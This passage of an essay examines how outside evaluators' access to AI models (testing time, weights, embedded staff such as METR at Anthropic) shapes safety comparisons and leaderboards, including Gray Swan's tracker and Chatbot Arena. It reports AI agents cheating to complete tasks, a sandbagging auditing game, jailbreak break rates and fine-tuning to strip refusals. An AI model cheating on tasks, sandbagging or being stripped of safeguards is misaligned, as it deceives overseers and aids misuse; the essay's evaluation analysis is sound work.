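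The recommended controls are mostly ordinary computer security: passwords that expire automatically, logged sessions, access limited to the task, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. They seem manageable for organisations that already guard valuable secrets. But a company should not use the ratings alone to decide what access to offer, because they cover the risks of giving evaluators access and not what evaluators would miss without it.

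The AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for evaluators to assess the characteristics they are testing. *Expanding External Access* lists information that the standard recommends sharing with them where relevant, including system prompts, internal results and known vulnerabilities. AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. That would be a useful minimum for comparisons, because evaluators could then test the worst version of a closed model that a customer can make.

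### Days of testing

AEF-1 describes 20 business days as often necessary for testing substantially new systems, in line with the EU Code. Actual testing times have been much shorter, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Its author, miclchen, used Claude to collect figures from public documents up to April 2026 and checked a sample by hand.

| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
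|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
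| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these evaluations lasted twenty business days (four weeks). The GPT-5 evaluation came closest, since METR received a first version of the model four weeks before the release. These figures may not be typical, because many companies don't disclose how long evaluators had.

Short access periods limit what evaluators can try. Apollo received versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and 26, less than two weeks before the launch. It expected that designing suitable experiments would take too long, so it gave no formal assessment. The auditors in the sandbagging game described earlier ran out of time after 240 person-hours. An institute would need ten people to put in that many hours over three working days.

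Anyone can keep testing a downloaded model for years. Developers of closed models could object that if evaluators get a window as long as four weeks before release, the model may change during that time, and they end up testing something customers never get. The best answer is probably to let evaluators continue after the release, on a version that the company promises to preserve.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

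*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that Anthropic had started giving METR "employee-like access", which goes further than a testing window. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. OpenAI had not yet announced plans for embedded evaluators.

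Under the agreement, Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified.

METR published its first results on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

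Outsiders can read that conclusion but can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

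The access still revealed something the public would otherwise have missed. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that number, but it would have fit 1.3 just as well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

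This was an assessment of the pace of research, not a white-box attack on Claude, so it does little to fix the safety comparisons in earlier sections. It also shows the limits of having access to only one company. Anthropic's version of a capability index showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Similar access to the competitors might show which is right.

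### Can evaluators be independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

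METR took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, and IT之家 reports that it accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. That removes a financial conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies to grant it access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR was willing to publicise the redactions, which suggests that its need for access hasn't silenced it so far.

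Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is weak on the most important point, because a bank, unlike an AI company, can't remove its examiners. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the company. A legal right of access would answer the objection better than any promise, and the EU Code comes closer to providing one than the American state laws do.

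The objection about staff time is easier to answer. About 15 interviews over 11 weeks can't have taken much of Anthropic's time, although setting up secure access probably took more. *Expanding External Access* suggests that companies appoint one person to coordinate an evaluation and use standard terms instead of negotiating new ones each time.

Trade secrets pose a harder problem, because a company has good reason to hide details that would help competitors, and readers would need some of those same details to check the result. Letting an evaluator see everything but publish only a conclusion is a sensible compromise, but the public then has to trust the evaluator.

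### If only a few evaluators get in

Even if a few vetted organisations had full access to closed models, many more people could examine open ones. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw. If 20 teams study an open model independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one finds it, compared with 10% if one equally skilled team studies a closed model with the same flaw. The real gap would be smaller because teams' methods overlap, and a vetted team may be better than average. But the closed model would still tend to look safer, even though every team had the same depth of access.

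Findings about closed models would also remain harder to replicate. Anyone can rerun a published attack on a downloaded model, while a result from inside a company may rest on redacted evidence and a model version that no longer exists. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

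Deeper access could reverse the imbalance in one respect. An evaluator with AL3 access to a closed model would know what was in its training data, and could then rule out memorised test questions. The evaluator couldn't do this for an open model whose training data is secret. For a fair comparison, the open model's developer would also have to give evaluators access to its training data.

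## Whether leaderboards should show the level of access

Most people see comparisons of AI models on leaderboards, where an entry may be little more than a name and a score. Some leaderboards also mark each model as open or closed, which shows whether readers can download the weights but not how the evaluators used them. For example, CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights when it tested the model's safeguards, but it attacked the model only with text. A reader who saw "open" next to the result might assume that CAISI had tried to train the refusals away. An access label would show what the evaluators used to get that score, such as text prompts, probabilities or the weights.

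### A safety tracker that marks closed models

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on December 1, 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Whitehead (2026) covered the launch in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, under a headline that described open models as faring worst.

That is not quite right for at least one of the benchmarks, which measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, led by GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated 0.8% of the time. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to *Агенти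 OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). But two closed models did even worse, with Grok 4.7 cheating 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

The developer seems to matter more here than whether the weights are public. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which describes another safety tracker, also found large differences between model families. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout the year it covers, while loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, which is also closed.

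An access label would add little to the cheating scores, because this test doesn't involve attacking the model. Evaluators give the agent a task and watch what it does, which they can do equally well through an API.

Access matters much more for two other benchmarks on the tracker, which measure how well safeguards hold when someone uses jailbreaks to seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The front page marks the four newest models as "Closed weights" and, for three of them, gives the chance that a single attempt will break the safeguards. It does not show next to the scores whether the companies' filters were on or whether the testers used open models' weights. The site has a separate methods page, but Gray Swan also offers press kits with charts and data. A newspaper could easily print a chart without the methods, so the label would have to be part of the chart.

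Leaderboards should also show the number of attempts. On the biological benchmark, Gray Swan gives Gemini 4 Neon a 6.2% chance of a break per attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in ten would be 47%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers can bypass safeguards about half the time when they get ten attempts. Readers might think the 6.2% and the "half" describe very different levels of protection, although they could describe the same one. Real attempts aren't independent, though, so readers can't reliably convert one figure into the other.

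Gray Swan finds new attacks through public contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the new version of its contest site offers $300,000 in prizes. In the November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which got past a model's safeguards. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The models are anonymous, so contestants can't easily use an open model's weights against it. The contest is therefore close to a matched-access comparison and doesn't measure what an attacker could do by retraining a downloaded copy.

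Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers private red-teaming, and safety training for companies that build open-weight models. Results that make open models look unsafe could help sell that training. This doesn't show that the scores are wrong. But outsiders can't simply repeat the tests, because the company keeps its questions private to stop developers from training on them. That makes it more important to state the settings behind each score.

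### When closed developers had the advantage

On Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates skill from pairwise contests. On the scale commonly used for such scores, the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_i - s_j)/400}},$$

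where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their scores.

The leaderboard lists each model's licence, so readers can tell whether it is open. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that the leaderboard left out other factors that affected the ranking. The unequal access here was in developers' access to the leaderboard and its data, not evaluators' access to the models.

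Closed developers received 61.4% of the data, open-weight models 29.7% and fully open-source models 8.9%. There were several reasons:

- **How often models appeared.** On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of the contests. The highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%.
- **Who ran the model.** Developers who served their own model through an API saw every prompt that users sent it. If another company hosted the model, the developer was often limited to public data or could request only 20% of the data involving the model. This affects open models in particular, because anyone can host them.
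- **Removals.** The site had almost stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had only 47 names. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or open-source.

When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test drawn from the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited, so a developer with more Arena data could climb the ranking without making a much better model.

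Some companies could also test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues measured how much this can help by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. A model with a 17-point lead wins only about 52% of the time, so small chance differences in results can move a model several places. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

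Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Each copy in the experiment had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. The highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would be expected to score about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high by luck. New votes after the release could remove this lucky gain, but Meta would still have learned which version voters liked best. The paper's simulations allow for real differences between versions, but its two summaries of the results are inconsistent. One gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and the other gives about 50 points from testing twenty.

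The main beneficiaries of unequal access were a few large companies rather than closed developers in general, so a licence label would not identify them. Meta, which did the most private testing, was releasing open weights. Google and OpenAI together received 39.6% of the data, while all the other closed developers combined received about 22%, less than the open-weight models did. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose open-weight models competed on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models rarely appeared. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their view of the site.

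A label reading "best of 27 private versions" would warn readers but give them no good way to correct the score. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses during development, but they recommend publishing every score permanently and capping private versions at, for instance, three at a time. These changes are better than a label here because they address the cause. Readers would still need to know the exact version of each model, because the site did not guarantee that the version it ranked was the one customers could use.

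### Measuring the lag between public models

A ranking of public models can also show how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026) measured this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, he measured the time between the first day a public closed model had reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public.

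| Open model | Score | First closed model to reach that score | Lag at release | Lag on December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi's lag grew by 29 days only because 29 days had passed since its release. The lag at release better measures how quickly its developer caught up. Someone choosing a model in December can use the later figure to see how old the equivalent closed model is.

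These dates can depend on a few points in one closed model's score. Claude Fable 5 must have scored at least 323, and it must have scored less than 337 because otherwise it would also have been the first to reach Kimi's score. As described earlier, Fable 5's safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index to a weaker model. Suppose Fable 5 scored 330 and would have scored 340 if it had answered every task itself. Kimi's lag on December 3 would then be 177 days instead of 93. The index that Raschka used may have been less affected, but readers can't tell from the two dates whether it was.

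The 93-day figure is still right for comparing what the public could use, since ordinary customers could not get Fable 5 without its safeguards. A comparison of what the companies could build would need the score with safeguards off. As Raschka notes, laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with private models, and no ranking of public models can show when.

### Arguments over an access label

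Casper and colleagues concluded that readers need to know what access and methods auditors had used in order to interpret the results properly. The same reasoning applies to a leaderboard that reports jailbreaks, because its scores come from similar tests. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to report at least the approximate version of a closed model and the date of the test, so that later readers know when not to expect the same behaviour. For an open model, they recommend recording where and when the evaluator downloaded it, along with the hardware and software. Evaluators already have most of this information, so publishing it should take little effort.

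To avoid clutter, a leaderboard could show only the access used and the state of the safeguards next to each score, and put the other facts on a page for each model. Listing all six extra facts for the 54 models on Gray Swan's biological benchmark would add 324 entries, and most visitors would ignore them.

An open model's developer could also use the label "tested with weights" to excuse any bad score, even if the model did badly against ordinary prompts too. Some readers might take the label as a warning about the model, when it describes a more thorough test. Showing two scores, one with matched access and one with the best available methods, would help more than the label alone because readers could see how much difference the access made.

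The most serious objection is that broad categories group very different evaluations together. "White-box" would cover both an afternoon of gradient attacks and OpenAI's far more intensive fine-tuning of gpt-oss. The levels AL1 to AL3 would have the same problem, because they combine access to the model with information and time. A downloaded model gives an evaluator most of the model access in AL3, but perhaps none of the information about its training data. A leaderboard should therefore name the strongest method used in each evaluation and its budget, instead of relying on a level.

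Access makes little difference to many ordinary tests. If two models answer the same mathematics questions, having one model's weights doesn't help evaluators raise its score unless they retrain it. An access label on every mathematics score would mostly be a distraction.

| Kind of score | Does evaluators' access change how to read it? | What to state |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Yes | Access used, outside safeguards, strongest attack, number of attempts |
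| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Safeguards, trained refusals, fine-tuning, tools |
| Deception and hidden faults | Yes | Whether evaluators could read the model's reasoning or activations |
| Perplexity and likelihood-scored questions | Yes, because most closed services don't allow the measurement | Scoring method |
| Ordinary tasks with written answers | Rarely | Version, date, tools, share of requests refused |
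| Votes by users | No | Version, private versions tested, how often each model appeared |

Even a complete label of each developer's access would not change what a leaderboard measures. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model performs in long and consequential tasks. That limitation would remain even if every developer had the same access to the votes.

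### An example entry

Suppose an evaluator tests an open model, Larch, and a closed model, Heron, on the same 200 harmful requests. The leaderboard shows the share of requests each model fulfilled under the strongest attack, so a lower score is safer. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Access used | Outside safeguards | Matched access | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch (open) | Weights | None | 18% | 91% |
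| Heron (closed) | Text only | On | 27% | 27% |

The models' own pages would give the details:

| | Larch | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 8-bit weights, downloaded November 3 | API version of October 28 |
| Test dates | November 9–20 | November 9–20 |
| Text attacks | Four methods, 50 attempts per request with each | The same |
| Strongest text attack | Another model rewrites the prompt | The request is spread over several messages |
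| Strongest attack overall | Fine-tuning to remove refusals | Same as the strongest text attack |
| Budget for text attacks | 40,000 attempts | 40,000 attempts |
| Extra budget | 20 hours on eight graphics processors, about $400 | None, because the service doesn't offer fine-tuning |

Larch ranks first under matched access, where it fulfilled 36 requests and Heron fulfilled 54. With the best available methods, Larch fulfilled 182 and ranks last. Heron has the same score in both columns because the evaluators had no stronger method to use on it.

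A company choosing a chatbot for its customers should look mainly at the matched column, because customers can only send text. If it chose Larch, it could also add its own filter. A government that wants to know what criminals could do with each model should look at the other column, because criminals can download and retrain Larch.

Neither column shows which model's trained refusals are stronger, because Heron had filters and Larch did not. If Heron's developer switched off the filters for the evaluators and the text attacks then succeeded 60% of the time, Larch's refusals would look much stronger. The leaderboard should put that result in its own row, marked "safeguards off", rather than replace the 27% with it, because the public can't use Heron without its filters.

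A third model, Osier, is also open but too large for the evaluator to fine-tune. Text attacks succeed on 25% of the requests. If the leaderboard copied that figure into the best-available column, Osier would rank above both Heron and Larch only because nobody had fine-tuned it. The entry should read "not tested", and Osier should have no rank in that column.
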